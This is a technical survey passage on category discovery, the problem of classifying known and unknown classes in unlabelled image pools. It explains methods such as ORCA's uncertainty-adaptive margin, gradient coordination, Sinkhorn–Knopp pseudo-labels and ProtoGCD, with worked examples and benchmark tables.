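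Better uncertainty estimates would not remove all such errors, because some unknown classes overlap with known ones, as in the network traffic that Zhao and colleagues studied.

The two-stage design is still used when classes arrive in stages. The method in *Exploring the Tradeoff Between Diversity and Discrimination for Continuous Category Discovery* (2025) compares each unlabelled sample with a prototype, or typical feature vector, of every known class. It splits the pool into known and unknown samples using a threshold on this similarity, together with a second split by a trained classifier. It then estimates the number of new classes and fits a Gaussian mixture to the samples classed as unknown.

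### One classifier for known and unknown classes

Cao and colleagues designed ORCA to learn both jobs in a single network. Its final layer has one output for each known class and one for each expected unknown class. A sample goes to the output with the highest score, and it counts as flagged if that output is one of the new ones. ORCA therefore has no flag threshold. The training loss has three terms, which carry equal weight:

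$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_S + \mathcal{L}_P + \mathcal{R}$$

The supervised loss $\mathcal{L}_S$ teaches the known classes from their labels. The pairwise loss $\mathcal{L}_P$ does the grouping. For each sample $x_i$ in a batch, ORCA finds a partner $x_i'$. For a labelled sample this is another sample of the same class, and for an unlabelled one it is the sample with the most similar features. The loss over all $N$ samples is

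$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{c} p(c \mid x_i)\, p(c \mid x_i'),$$

where $c$ runs over all outputs, known and new. The inner sum is the probability that the two samples receive the same label if the network draws each label at random from its own prediction. With two outputs, a pair whose predictions are both (0.9, 0.1) has a loss of 0.20. The loss is 0.69 if both predictions are (0.5, 0.5) and 1.71 if they are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Training thus pushes neighbours towards the same output, and towards confidence in it.

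The pairwise loss does not determine which output they share, so a network could satisfy it by putting every sample in one class. The regulariser $\mathcal{R}$ prevents this. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the network's average prediction $\bar p$ and an even spread over all $C$ outputs:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{c} \bar p_c \log (C\,\bar p_c)$$

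In the running example, with five equally common classes and five outputs, a network that gives every class its own output has $\mathcal{R} = 0$. A network that puts U1 into the output for K1 leaves one new output empty and has $\mathcal{R} = 0.28$. A network that puts every class into the same output has $\mathcal{R} = 1.61$.

The regulariser assumes that the pool is spread evenly across classes, but real classes differ in size. Cao and colleagues tested this by removing samples until the largest class had ten times as many as the smallest. The regulariser still raised accuracy on the unknown classes, from 61.4 to 82.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 35.4 to 37.2 per cent on CIFAR-100. With balanced CIFAR-100 classes, removing it cut accuracy from 43.0 to 25.9 per cent.

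### The uncertainty-adaptive margin

With these three terms alone, the network remains strongly biased towards the known classes. Labels make it learn the known classes quickly, so their samples soon form tight clusters while the unknown classes are still spread out. The nearest neighbor of an unknown sample may then belong to a known class. The pairwise loss pairs the two and pulls the unknown sample into the known class, and further training reinforces the mistake.

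Cao and colleagues counter this by slowing down the known classes. They scale all features $f_i$ and all output weights $W_c$ to length one, so that each logit is a cosine, $\cos_{ic} = W_c^\top f_i$. This stops the known outputs from gaining an advantage through larger weights. They then add a margin to the cosine of the correct class $y_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{s(\cos_{i y_i} + \lambda \bar u)}}{e^{s(\cos_{i y_i} + \lambda \bar u)} + \sum_{c \neq y_i} e^{s \cos_{ic}}}$$

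Here $n$ is the number of labelled samples, $s = 10$ is a scale and $\lambda = 1$ sets the strength of the margin. The uncertainty $\bar u$ is the average, over the $m$ samples of the unlabelled pool, of one minus the highest probability:

$$\bar u = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Bigl(1 - \max_c p(c \mid x_j)\Bigr)$$

If a labelled sample has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to its own class and 0.5 to the only other class, the scaled difference without a margin is $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.31$. Adding a margin of $\bar u = 0.5$ raises the difference to $10 \times (0.6 + 0.5 - 0.5) = 6$ and lowers the loss to about 0.002.

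| Average uncertainty | Scaled difference | Loss | Pull on the correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |

The last column is the size of the gradient, which determines how hard training pushes this sample towards its class. At an uncertainty of 0.5 the push is about a hundredth of its normal strength, so training does little to tighten the class. Margins in other classifiers usually do the opposite by subtracting from the correct class's score, which makes the task harder and the clusters tighter.

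Early in training, the network's predictions are uncertain for most of the pool, so the margin is large and the known classes stay loosely clustered. As the unknown samples are assigned to their own outputs, $\bar u$ falls, the margin shrinks and the labels regain their full effect.

### What the margin adds

Cao and colleagues compared ORCA with systems that first flag unknown samples and then cluster them. One used FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that trains on its own confident predictions. It flagged the samples with the lowest softmax confidence and grouped them with k-means. Cao and colleagues set the confidence threshold using the true proportion of known and unknown samples, which a real system would not know. Another system used CGDL, an open-set recognition method with its own rejection rule. Half the classes in each dataset were unknown, and the table gives accuracy on those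 classes. The fourth dataset contains 93,718 mouse cells of 50 types, with the labelled and unlabelled cells taken from different tissues.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | Mouse cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, then k-means | 50.4 | 23.5 | 36.7 | not applicable |
| CGDL, then k-means | 44.6 | 22.5 | 33.8 | 30.4 |
| ORCA without margin | 86.6 | 32.0 | 43.7 | 35.1 |
| ORCA, fixed margin of 0.5 | 88.2 | 40.0 | 66.2 | 48.6 |
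| ORCA, adaptive margin | 90.4 | 43.0 | 72.1 | 65.2 |

On ImageNet-100, joint training without a margin scored only seven points higher than FixMatch with k-means. Adding the margin to correct for the bias raised the score by another 28 points, so one shared classifier was not enough without that correction. Flagging first gave almost no improvement, since k-means on the pretrained features of the whole pool, with no flagging, scored 35.7.

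The gap is wider in overall accuracy, where ORCA reached 77.8 per cent and FixMatch 34.9. Known samples make up a third of the pool, and ORCA's overall accuracy is the correspondingly weighted average of its accuracies on known classes (89.1) and unknown classes (72.1). The same calculation for FixMatch gives 46 rather than 34.9, probably because its separate scores for known and unknown classes do not count every confusion between the two groups.

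With a fixed margin, raising accuracy on one group of classes lowers it on the other. On CIFAR-100, increasing the margin from 0.3 to 0.7 raised accuracy on unknown classes from 35.7 to 42.2 per cent but lowered it on known classes from 62.4 to 42.9. The adaptive margin reached 43.0 on unknown classes and 66.9 on known ones. Most of that benefit comes from letting the margin shrink rather than from measuring uncertainty. A margin that decreased linearly during training reached 40.7 on unknown classes and 65.1 on known ones, and a margin based on entropy reached 41.7 and 66.5.

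ORCA uses a single uncertainty value, $\bar u$, for the whole pool. This value would not change if U1 and U2 exchanged all their samples, so it controls the pace of training but does not identify any class. The pairwise loss groups samples by comparing their features. ORCA depends less on accurate uncertainty than a two-stage system that thresholds it, because an error in $\bar u$ makes training somewhat too fast or too slow but does not misplace a particular sample. Varying $\lambda$ between 0.6 and 1.4 changed accuracy on the unknown classes of CIFAR-100 by less than one point.

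ORCA does not need the exact number of unknown classes, since it can leave surplus outputs unused, but it does need the unlabelled pool. With labels for only 10 per cent of the known-class samples, it still scored 60.5 per cent on the unknown classes of ImageNet-100, against 33.7 per cent for the FixMatch system.

### The bias in later methods

The bias towards known classes persisted after ORCA. *SECOS* (2026) reports that training with labels only for known classes shifts the logits strongly towards those classes, so the network often misclassifies unknown samples. To correct this, it adds about as many unknown samples with confident pseudo-labels as there are labelled known samples.

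Ye, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Hurts*, trace the bias to the same difference in pace. They fine-tuned a pretrained network through small added modules and varied the modules' size and strength. Accuracy on known classes stayed stable while accuracy on unknown classes fluctuated widely. They also point to the makeup of training batches as a cause. Many methods fill each batch with equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled samples, so the network sees labelled samples more often than their share of the data would warrant. Ye and colleagues add a loss that aligns the distribution of predictions across classes.

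Other methods reintroduce flagging into joint training in a softer form. *Relational Retrieval* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains one binary classifier per known class to separate it from all others. These classifiers give every unlabelled sample a weight for being known and a weight for being unknown, and the weights determine how strongly each part of the loss acts on the sample. Because no sample is permanently assigned to either side, later training can still correct a wrong weight.

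Xu and colleagues give each probably unknown sample a signature, which is its set of cosine similarities to the known prototypes. They add a loss that trains samples with similar features to have similar signatures. Removing this loss lowered accuracy on the unknown classes of ImageNet-100 from 82.1 to 79.0 per cent. Like distances to the known centres, the signatures are identical for U1 and U2. The loss weights each pair of samples by how similar their features are, which keeps it from pulling U1 and U2 together, but it doesn't push them apart.

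### The Energy-Aware Gradient Coordinator

Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in Gradient Entanglement*, measured the conflict between the two kinds of learning directly. Training moves a network's weights along a gradient, which here is the sum of a gradient from the labelled samples and one from the unlabelled samples. Let $\hat g_L$ be the gradient that the supervised loss would give alone, and $g$ the combined gradient. Their *gradient deviation coefficient* is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

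$$\mathrm{GDC} = 1 - \frac{\langle \hat g_L, g\rangle}{\lVert \hat g_L\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

It is zero when the unlabelled samples do not change the direction of learning. For SimGCD, it averaged 0.27 on CUB over the first 200 training steps, which corresponds to an angle of about 43 degrees.

The *subspace overlap coefficient* measures the opposite influence, of known classes on unknown ones. If $P$ projects onto the main directions in which the known-class features vary, and $Z$ contains the features of the unknown samples, then

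$$\mathrm{SOC} = \frac{\lVert Z P\rVert^2}{\lVert Z\rVert^2}.$$

This is the share of the unknown features' squared length that lies in the known directions. For SimGCD it was 0.65 on CUB and 0.86 on aircraft. Zheng and colleagues found that it rises sharply early in training and stays high, and they conclude that the known classes attract the unknown ones. But classes can stay separate even when this share is high. In the running example, the main known direction is horizontal, so U1 and U2, centred at (0, 6) and (0, −6), have an overlap of only about 3 per cent. U3, centred at (9, 0), has an overlap of 99 per cent, but its centre is 6 units from K2's, the same distance as between the centres of K1 and K2.

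Their *Energy-Aware Gradient Coordinator* changes the gradients of an existing method and leaves its losses alone. It has two parts:

- For labelled samples, it pulls the features $z$ towards the features $\hat z$ of a reference network, which has learned only from labels and stays frozen. It does so by adding $\lambda_a(z - \hat z)$ to the gradient, with $\lambda_a = 0.7$.
- For unlabelled samples, it removes part of the gradient that lies in the known directions, so that unknown classes can develop in other directions.

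The second part would harm the known samples in the pool if it treated all samples alike. The coordinator therefore computes an "energy ratio" for each sample, which has nothing to do with the energy score for flagging. With $S$ for a matrix that projects softly onto the known directions, the ratio, the weight $\tau$ and the corrected gradient are

$$E(z) = \frac{z^\top S z}{\lVert z \rVert^2}, \qquad \tau = 1 - \frac{E(z)}{\bar E}, \qquad g_z \leftarrow g_z - \lambda_p\, \tau\, g_z S,$$

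where $\bar E$ is the average ratio of the labelled samples and $\lambda_p = 0.5$. A sample that lies in the known directions as much as a typical labelled one has a weight near zero, and its gradient hardly changes. Samples that lie mostly outside them lose more of the known component.

The energy ratio is thus a flag score used during training, and it has the same weaknesses as other flag scores. With a hard projection onto the horizontal axis, the ratio in the running example is 0 at the centres of U1 and U2 and 1 at the centres of K2 and U3. The coordinator would therefore treat U3 as a known class. It would also give U1 and U2 the same weight, so the host method still has to do the grouping.

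Adding the coordinator to four methods on five datasets raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points on unknown classes and 1.2 points on known classes. In a test with SelEx, removing the known component equally from all unlabelled samples, instead of using the energy-based weights, lowered accuracy on known classes by an average of 4.7 points.

Gradient direction does not explain every case. SelEx gained the most on CUB, from 72.8 to 87.9 per cent on unknown species, although its gradient deviation there was only 0.0005 to begin with. The first part of the coordinator alone raised the result on unknown species to 85.9 per cent. Holding the labelled features near a fixed reference evidently helps SelEx, but it can hardly do so by correcting a distorted gradient.

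### Current scores on the same datasets

The table gives accuracy on the unknown classes. Every method uses the same pretrained network, a vision transformer trained with DINO. The last two columns for each dataset show a method before and after Zheng and colleagues added their coordinator. SPTNet alternates between training the network and training small additions to its input. The k-means results come from Xu and colleagues.

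| Method | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with coordinator | ImageNet-100, alone | ImageNet-100, with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means on DINO features | 50.8 | – | 71.3 | – |
| ORCA | 63.9 | – | 79.6 | – |
| SimGCD | 77.8 | 81.0 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| LegoGCD | 82.5 | 83.0 | 82.1 | 80.1 |
| SPTNet | 75.6 | 83.5 | 81.4 | 80.4 |
| SelEx | 76.3 | 69.7 | 77.8 | 86.5 |

The best score on ImageNet-100 is 86.5 per cent, up from ORCA's 72.1 in 2021. Much of that progress comes from the pretrained features. DINO was trained on all of ImageNet without labels, and k-means on its features, also without labels, scores 71.3. ORCA scores 79.6 with the newer network and beats SimGCD. ORCA's two CIFAR-100 results are not comparable because the 2021 test had 50 unknown classes and the current one has 20.

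The coordinator has mixed effects on these two datasets. It lowered the scores of LegoGCD and SPTNet on ImageNet-100. It lowered SelEx's score by 6.6 points on CIFAR-100 but raised it by 8.7 on ImageNet-100. Zheng and colleagues tuned its settings on CUB with SimGCD and kept them fixed for the other methods and datasets, so other combinations might do better with different settings.

Changing the features themselves brings gains of similar size. *Identifying Latent Concepts and Structures for Generalized Category Discovery* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) rewrites the features of image patches as mixtures of 12 to 16 learned building blocks before passing them to the classifier. Across four methods, accuracy on unknown classes rose by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.0 on ImageNet-100, while accuracy on known classes fell by 0.3 on both. Dai and colleagues suggest that the network shifts some of its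 capacity from known classes to new ones. ORCA's fixed margin showed the same trade-off in a much stronger form.

Differences of two or three points need careful interpretation, because reported baseline scores vary by as much. Zheng and colleagues report 82.5 for LegoGCD alone on the unknown classes of CIFAR-100, while Dai and colleagues report 78.7. Both groups match outputs to classes over the whole pool. The 2026 study of that protocol found that it inflated scores by at most about two points on CIFAR-100 and not at all on ImageNet-100, so the matching does not explain the general level of these scores.

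### Classes that appear after training

A jointly trained network has outputs only for the classes in its pool. If a new class appears later, the network assigns samples of that class to existing outputs, as an ordinary classifier does. *ProtoGCD* therefore adds a threshold after joint training. It treats both the known and the newly discovered classes as familiar, and rejects a sample if its highest probability, or another standard flag score, is too low. The rejected samples again share a single label, and dividing them into classes requires a new pool and another round of clustering or training.

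## Uncertain pseudo-labels for classes without labels

Many networks that learn known and unknown classes together train on pseudo-labels. Keeping only the pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold, as FixMatch does, works well when the unlabelled pool contains only known classes. An unknown class has no labelled examples, so its pseudo-labels are more likely to be wrong and harder to correct.

### Why unknown classes make pseudo-labels riskier

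When a network wrongly labels a sample of K1 as K2, the labelled samples of K1 counteract the mistake by pulling that region of feature space towards K1's output. U1 has no labelled samples to counteract a mistake. Suppose a network has three new outputs, A, B and C, and initially assigns the left half of U1 to A and the right half to B. Training on these pseudo-labels makes the network more certain of the split without worsening its fit to the labels of K1 and K2.

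A confidence threshold does not reliably filter out such errors. *C-Score* (2026) points out that unknown samples with confident predictions enter training just as known ones do. *Generalized Category Discovery via Reciprocal Learning and Class-Wise Distribution Regularization* (2025) also describes threshold-based pseudo-labels as seriously limited when the pool contains unknown classes.

In *Sharpness-aware Dynamic Anchor Selection for Generalized Category Discovery*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) also blame the pretrained networks, which favour certain visual patterns whether or not those patterns define a class. For example, the attention maps in *ProtoGCD* show the pretrained DINO network attending to tree branches or water around a bird. A network that groups birds by the water around them can group them wrongly with high confidence.

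The numbering of the new outputs is also arbitrary, and *SECOS* objects that such labels carry no explicit meaning. If a method reclusters the pool every round, the numbering can change, and the new pseudo-labels then contradict the old ones. *Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) addresses this by fixing the position of every class prototype in advance and adding a matching step that keeps label assignments consistent.

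### Filling classes of a fixed size

*Towards Realistic Semi-Supervised Learning* (Rizve, Kardan and Shah, 2022) introduced an early pseudo-label method for this task, one year after ORCA. The network has one output per class, known or new, and is trained with a single cross-entropy loss, without pretrained features. To keep it from assigning every example to the known classes, the method requires the pseudo-labels to match the size of each class in the pool, which it assumes is given.

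Let $P_{ic}$ be the predicted probability that sample $i$ belongs to class $c$, let $N$ be the number of unlabelled samples and let $N_c$ be the number in class $c$. The pseudo-labels form a matrix $A$ that minimises

$$-\sum_{i,c} A_{ic} \log P_{ic} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c A_{ic} = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad \sum_i A_{ic} = \frac{N_c}{N}.$$

Every sample thus has the same total weight, every class receives its expected share, and the assignment otherwise follows the predictions as closely as possible. This is a transport problem, like shipping goods from $N$ suppliers to $C$ customers with fixed orders. The *Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm* finds an approximate solution of the form

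$$A = \mathrm{diag}(m)\,(P/N)^{\lambda}\,\mathrm{diag}(n),$$

where $m$ and $n$ are scaling factors for the rows and columns, and a larger $\lambda$ gives sharper assignments. It rescales the columns to the right class sizes, then the rows to the right sample weights, and repeats. Rizve and colleagues use three rounds.

Suppose a pool has four samples and two outputs, K2 and one new class, and each class should receive two samples. The table uses $\lambda = 1$ and scales every row to sum to one.

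| Sample | Prediction (K2, new) | Pseudo-label (K2, new) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.24, 0.76 |

K2 has the higher prediction for all four samples, and the predictions add up to 3.15 for K2 and 0.85 for the new class. The first step multiplies the K2 column by 0.63 and the new column by 2.35. After three rounds the totals are 2.01 and 1.99, and samples 3 and 4 have moved to the new class.

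The constraint sets how many samples go to the new class, and the algorithm uses the predictions to choose them. If samples 1 and 2 were the unknown ones, the algorithm would label them K2 and send the two real K2 samples to the new class. This could happen with U3, since the classifier in the running example assigns U3 to K2 more confidently than it does most of K2's own samples.

Rizve and colleagues convert a pseudo-label to a *hard* one, with all the weight on a single class, if its weight for a new class exceeds 0.5. Other unlabelled samples keep *soft* labels, spread over several classes. They also make two randomly altered copies of each image and train the network on each copy with the pseudo-label of the other.

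### Matching sizes to outputs without names

If the unknown classes differ in size, the algorithm must also match each size to a new output. Rizve and colleagues rank the outputs by the total probability that the network currently assigns to each, then give the largest size to the output with the largest total, and so on down the ranking. For example, suppose the three unknown classes have 250, 150 and 100 samples, and outputs A, B and C currently total 90, 240 and 170. Then B receives 250, C receives 150 and A receives 100.

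This reordering solves the naming problem without identifying which class each output represents. But if an early mistake gives a small class's output many samples, the constraint will keep assigning it samples from other classes.

Class sizes are rarely known in practice. Rizve and colleagues tested the effect of using wrong sizes on uneven versions of CIFAR-100, in which the largest class had 10 or 20 times as many samples as the smallest. The table gives percentage accuracy on the unknown classes.

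| Class sizes given to the algorithm | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 28.6 | 22.9 |
| True sizes | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Estimated during training | 31.3 | 24.0 |

The estimate starts with equal class sizes and is updated from the network's own predictions every few epochs (passes through the training data). Assuming equal sizes lowered the score by about two points, and using the estimate recovered most or all of that loss. *Long-Tailed Learning for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) takes this further by learning the class distribution and running Sinkhorn–Knopp on a large queue of stored samples, so that rare classes are more likely to be present.

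### Uncertainty as a softmax temperature

Even with the right class sizes, many pseudo-labels are wrong. Discarding the least certain ones would require another threshold and waste data, so Rizve and colleagues keep them all and use each one's uncertainty to adjust how the network learns from it.

They measure uncertainty as the variance of the predictions over $T$ random alterations of the same image, such as crops, flips and colour changes:

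$$u(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(p^{(t)}(x) - \bar p(x)\bigr)^2$$

where $p^{(t)}$ is the prediction for alteration $t$ and $\bar p$ is the average. If four alterations give a class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the variance is 0.0025. If they give 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.16.

The uncertainty then becomes the sample's softmax temperature:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)/u(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/u(x)}}$$

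With logits of (2, 1), an ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.73. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits to (4, 2) and raises the probability to about 0.88, while a temperature of 2 halves them to (1, 0.5) and lowers it to about 0.62. The temperature rises with uncertainty, so predictions become less confident as uncertainty increases.

Raw variances are small, so Rizve and colleagues divide them by the largest variance in the dataset and clip the result to between 0.1 and 1, which means the temperature never reaches 2. The least stable samples get an ordinary softmax, with a temperature of 1, and all others get a sharper one.

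The temperature also changes how strongly a pseudo-label acts on the logits. For cross-entropy, the size of the gradient on the first logit is $|p_1 - q_1|/u$, where $q_1$ is the pseudo-label's weight on the first class. With logits of (2, 1) it takes these values:

| Temperature | Probability of the first class | Gradient if the pseudo-label is the first class | Gradient if it is the second class |
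|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

At a temperature of 0.1, a pseudo-label that agrees with the prediction has almost no effect, while one that disagrees pulls nearly 14 times as hard as at a temperature of 1. Stable samples therefore affect training mainly when the class-size constraint moves them to another class. The strong pull corrects errors quickly if the constraint is right, but it pushes stable, correct predictions towards the wrong class if the assumed class sizes are wrong.

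Labelled samples keep a fixed temperature, usually 0.1. Rizve and colleagues raised it to 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when half the known-class samples had labels, because with that many labels a low temperature biased the network more strongly towards the known classes.

### Results, and what the temperature adds

The table gives accuracy on the unknown classes, which were half of all classes in each dataset. Only 10 per cent of the known-class samples had labels, and the network was given the true number of classes.

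| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 71.2 | 33.6 | 42.2 | 14.4 |
| ORCA | 85.5 | 31.8 | 60.5 | – |
| Rizve and colleagues | 89.6 | 52.1 | 67.8 | 20.5 |

An unknown sample assigned to a known class's output counts as an error before the matching starts, so the swaps that inflate scores under global matching cannot occur here. The lead over UNO was also large on photographs of pets (36.1 versus 22.7 per cent), aircraft (41.2 versus 24.7) and cars (37.1 versus 15.7).

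Rizve and colleagues then removed the hard pseudo-labels and the uncertainty-guided temperature, separately and together. Each cell lists accuracy on known classes first, then on unknown classes.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96.0, 84.4 | 69.2, 46.5 | 38.1, 17.5 |
| Temperature only | 95.0, 86.6 | 69.4, 46.6 | 41.3, 16.0 |
| Hard labels only | 95.8, 87.9 | 66.9, 48.1 | 34.9, 21.0 |
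| Both | 94.9, 89.6 | 68.5, 52.1 | 39.5, 20.5 |

Most of the lead over ORCA on CIFAR-100 does not depend on uncertainty, since the version with neither part already scores 46.5 per cent on unknown classes. Adding the temperature to the hard labels raised accuracy on unknown classes by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 points on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it lowered accuracy on unknown classes by 0.5 points but raised accuracy on known classes from 34.9 to 39.5 per cent.

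The modest effect makes sense because the temperature, like other single-number scores, cannot distinguish U1 from U2. It affects how strongly each pseudo-label influences training, while the class-size constraint and the network's features determine how examples are grouped.

### The confidence gap between known and unknown classes

Networks are usually more confident about known classes, which is a further problem for methods that rank all pseudo-labels by confidence. *ProtoGCD* attributes this *confidence gap* to having labels only for the known classes.

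The confidence gap between known and unknown classes interferes with the regulariser that many methods use to spread predictions evenly over all outputs. Suppose half the samples and half the outputs belong to known classes, and the network classifies every sample correctly. It puts 0.9 of the probability on the known outputs for known samples, but still puts 0.4 there for unknown samples because it is less certain about them. The average probability on the known outputs is then 0.65, even though the network assigns 50 per cent of samples to known classes. The regulariser pushes that average towards 0.5. At the same confidence levels, the average reaches 0.5 only when the network assigns 20 per cent of samples to known classes.

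*ProtoGCD* nevertheless uses such a regulariser, on the grounds that an even average probability across classes does not force each class to receive the same number of samples, so the regulariser can also suit classes of uneven size. On Herbarium 19, whose class sizes are very uneven, removing the regulariser lowered overall accuracy from 44.5 to 29.4 per cent.

The method adapts its pseudo-labels to each sample and to the stage of training:

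1. Every class, known or new, has a *prototype*, a feature vector of length one that the network learns.
2. For each unlabelled sample, the network finds the two most similar prototypes, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and computes the *prototype confidence* $e^{\mu_1^\top f/\tau} / e^{\mu_2^\top f/\tau}$ from the features $f$ and a temperature $\tau$. This is the ratio of the two highest probabilities.
3. The most confident samples receive hard pseudo-labels. Their share grows in equal steps from zero to 100 per cent over the first 100 of 200 epochs.
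4. The others receive soft labels, computed at half the temperature of the ordinary prediction. This doubles the logits, so a prediction of 0.73 against 0.27 becomes a label of 0.88 against 0.12.

The ratio depends only on the two most probable classes. A sample with top-two probabilities of 0.45 and 0.44 is ambiguous and has a ratio of 1.02, while one with 0.40 and 0.02 is clear and has a ratio of 20, even though its maximum probability is lower.

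The ranking mixes known and unknown samples, so where the confidence gap exists, known samples will probably fill most of the early quota of hard labels. From epoch 100 onwards every sample has a hard label, however uncertain it is, so uncertainty only determines when a sample receives one.

The table shows accuracy on known and unknown classes for versions of *ProtoGCD* with successively more components. All versions learn from the true labels and from *contrastive learning*, which trains the network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features for different images. The separation loss pushes prototypes apart.

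| Added parts | CIFAR-100 | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4, 45.3 | 33.1, 33.9 |
| Pseudo-labels | 71.9, 53.7 | 36.2, 36.0 |
| Even-spread regulariser | 44.0, 2.2 | 42.5, 10.0 |
| Pseudo-labels and regulariser | 79.6, 79.9 | 56.6, 53.3 |
| Pseudo-labels, regulariser and separation loss | 82.9, 80.0 | 62.5, 53.9 |

Pseudo-labels alone give a modest gain, and the regulariser alone ruins the grouping because it spreads predictions without a guide to which samples belong together. Combining them adds more than 25 points on the unknown classes of CIFAR-100. The adaptive schedule contributes much less. Replacing it with a fixed half-and-half mix of hard and soft labels lowers overall accuracy by about two points, whereas leaving the soft labels unsharpened lowers it by about 20.

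*ProtoGCD* was 2.0 to 2.8 points more accurate than SimGCD on the unknown classes of CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100, CUB and Aircraft, 0.1 points more accurate on those of Herbarium 19 and 0.8 points less accurate on those of Stanford Cars. The difference between accuracy on known and unknown classes shrank from 15.2 to 12.3 points on ImageNet-100 but grew from 26.9 to 29.5 on Stanford Cars. These figures measure only accuracy, and *ProtoGCD* leaves the confidence gap as an open problem.

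Peng and colleagues try to narrow the gap by choosing a few reliable examples, called anchors, for each unknown class. After every epoch, they find the sample in the densest part of each new group, take its nearest neighbours as candidates, and keep those with the highest predicted probability. These anchors receive hard labels and join the labelled set for the next epoch. Adding anchors to SimGCD raised accuracy on the unknown species of CUB from 57.7 to 66.2 per cent, and to 68.9 per cent when training also penalised solutions that were sensitive to small changes in the network's weights.

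### Stable predictions can be wrong

The main objection to these uses of uncertainty is that a prediction can be stable but wrong. Low variance over random alterations shows only that the alterations do not change the prediction.

With the original two-output classifier of the running example, shifting a sample at the centre of U1 by half a unit gives a probability of K2 of 0.05 on one side and 0.95 on the other, a variance of 0.20. At the centre of U3, the same shifts leave the probability of K2 at practically 1. The variance is therefore zero, and the method would treat the wrong label as highly reliable. Adding new outputs does not remove the problem, because a network that put U1 and U2 into the same new group, with its boundaries far from both centres, would also make stable predictions at both.

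Variance also depends on which image alterations the designer chooses. The images in Clevr-4 can be grouped by colour or by shape, and random colour changes would make a correct colour prediction unstable but leave a shape prediction unaffected. If the known classes are defined by colour, grouping by shape would be wrong but have the lower uncertainty.

*Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, although it reports confidence rather than variance. Its classifier places a sample of an unknown species in a broader category, such as its genus. On iNaturalist19, a collection of plant and animal photographs, accuracy rose with confidence among samples that the trained model assigned to a known class, but the two were unrelated among samples it assigned to a broader category, and so treated as unknown.

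They also recorded when each pseudo-label first appeared. Correct labels came mostly early in training, while labels that were too specific for unknown samples came later, in separate peaks. This suggests a risk in *ProtoGCD*'s schedule, which relies more on the network as training proceeds, although the two methods differ too much for the result to apply directly.

Wallin and colleagues respond with two changes that make labels more reliable. The first makes them less specific by adding up the probabilities of a category and everything below it, so that 0.35 for "unknown finch" and 0.55 for various known finches give a 0.90 label of "some kind of finch". The second makes them less frequent by stopping new labels for a category once its first wave has passed. Neither helps with grouping, since two unknown finches of different species would receive the same label.

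Experiments by Peng and colleagues support the objection as it applies to grouping itself. On the unknown species of CUB, choosing anchors by highest probability alone gave 64.9 per cent and by density alone 65.7, while combining the two gave 68.9. On ImageNet-100 the difference was about one point. Peng and colleagues explain that either criterion alone may select noisy samples that the model has already overfitted.

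*ProtoGCD* cites a theoretical bound on the harm from wrong hard pseudo-labels. With $K$ classes, a maximum loss of $B$ and a share $\epsilon$ of samples with wrong pseudo-labels, training on pseudo-labels adds at most $2KB\epsilon$ to the loss, plus terms that shrink with more data. Confidence matters in this bound only if it lowers $\epsilon$. With 100 classes, $2KB\epsilon$ reaches $B$ when 0.5 per cent of the samples have wrong labels, so the bound offers no practical guarantee.

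### Estimating uncertainty about group membership

Newer methods address uncertainty about the group itself, or avoid forcing an uncertain sample into one. *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (Xiong, Lai and Wang, 2026) deals with classes that arrive in stages. It focuses on samples that fit no known class confidently and no new group reliably. It gives each such sample a temporary "virtual" category instead of a pseudo-label, so the network can learn from the sample without committing it to a class.

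*Reliable Confidence Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery* aims to calibrate the model's epistemic uncertainty and extends that calibration to the unlabelled pool by aligning confidence between altered copies of an image. It reports a smaller loss of accuracy on known classes without harm to the discovery of new ones. Agreement between copies still measures stability, so the objection about stable errors also applies to the unknown classes here.

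A Bayesian clustering model can compare whole groupings instead of repeated predictions for one image. *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* starts from a few samples and adds others as long as the probability that the entire subset is grouped correctly stays above a threshold $\gamma$. Adding a sample that is equally likely to belong to any of $k$ clusters divides this probability by $k$. With four clusters, it would lower a probability of 0.88 to 0.22, so the procedure leaves the sample out.

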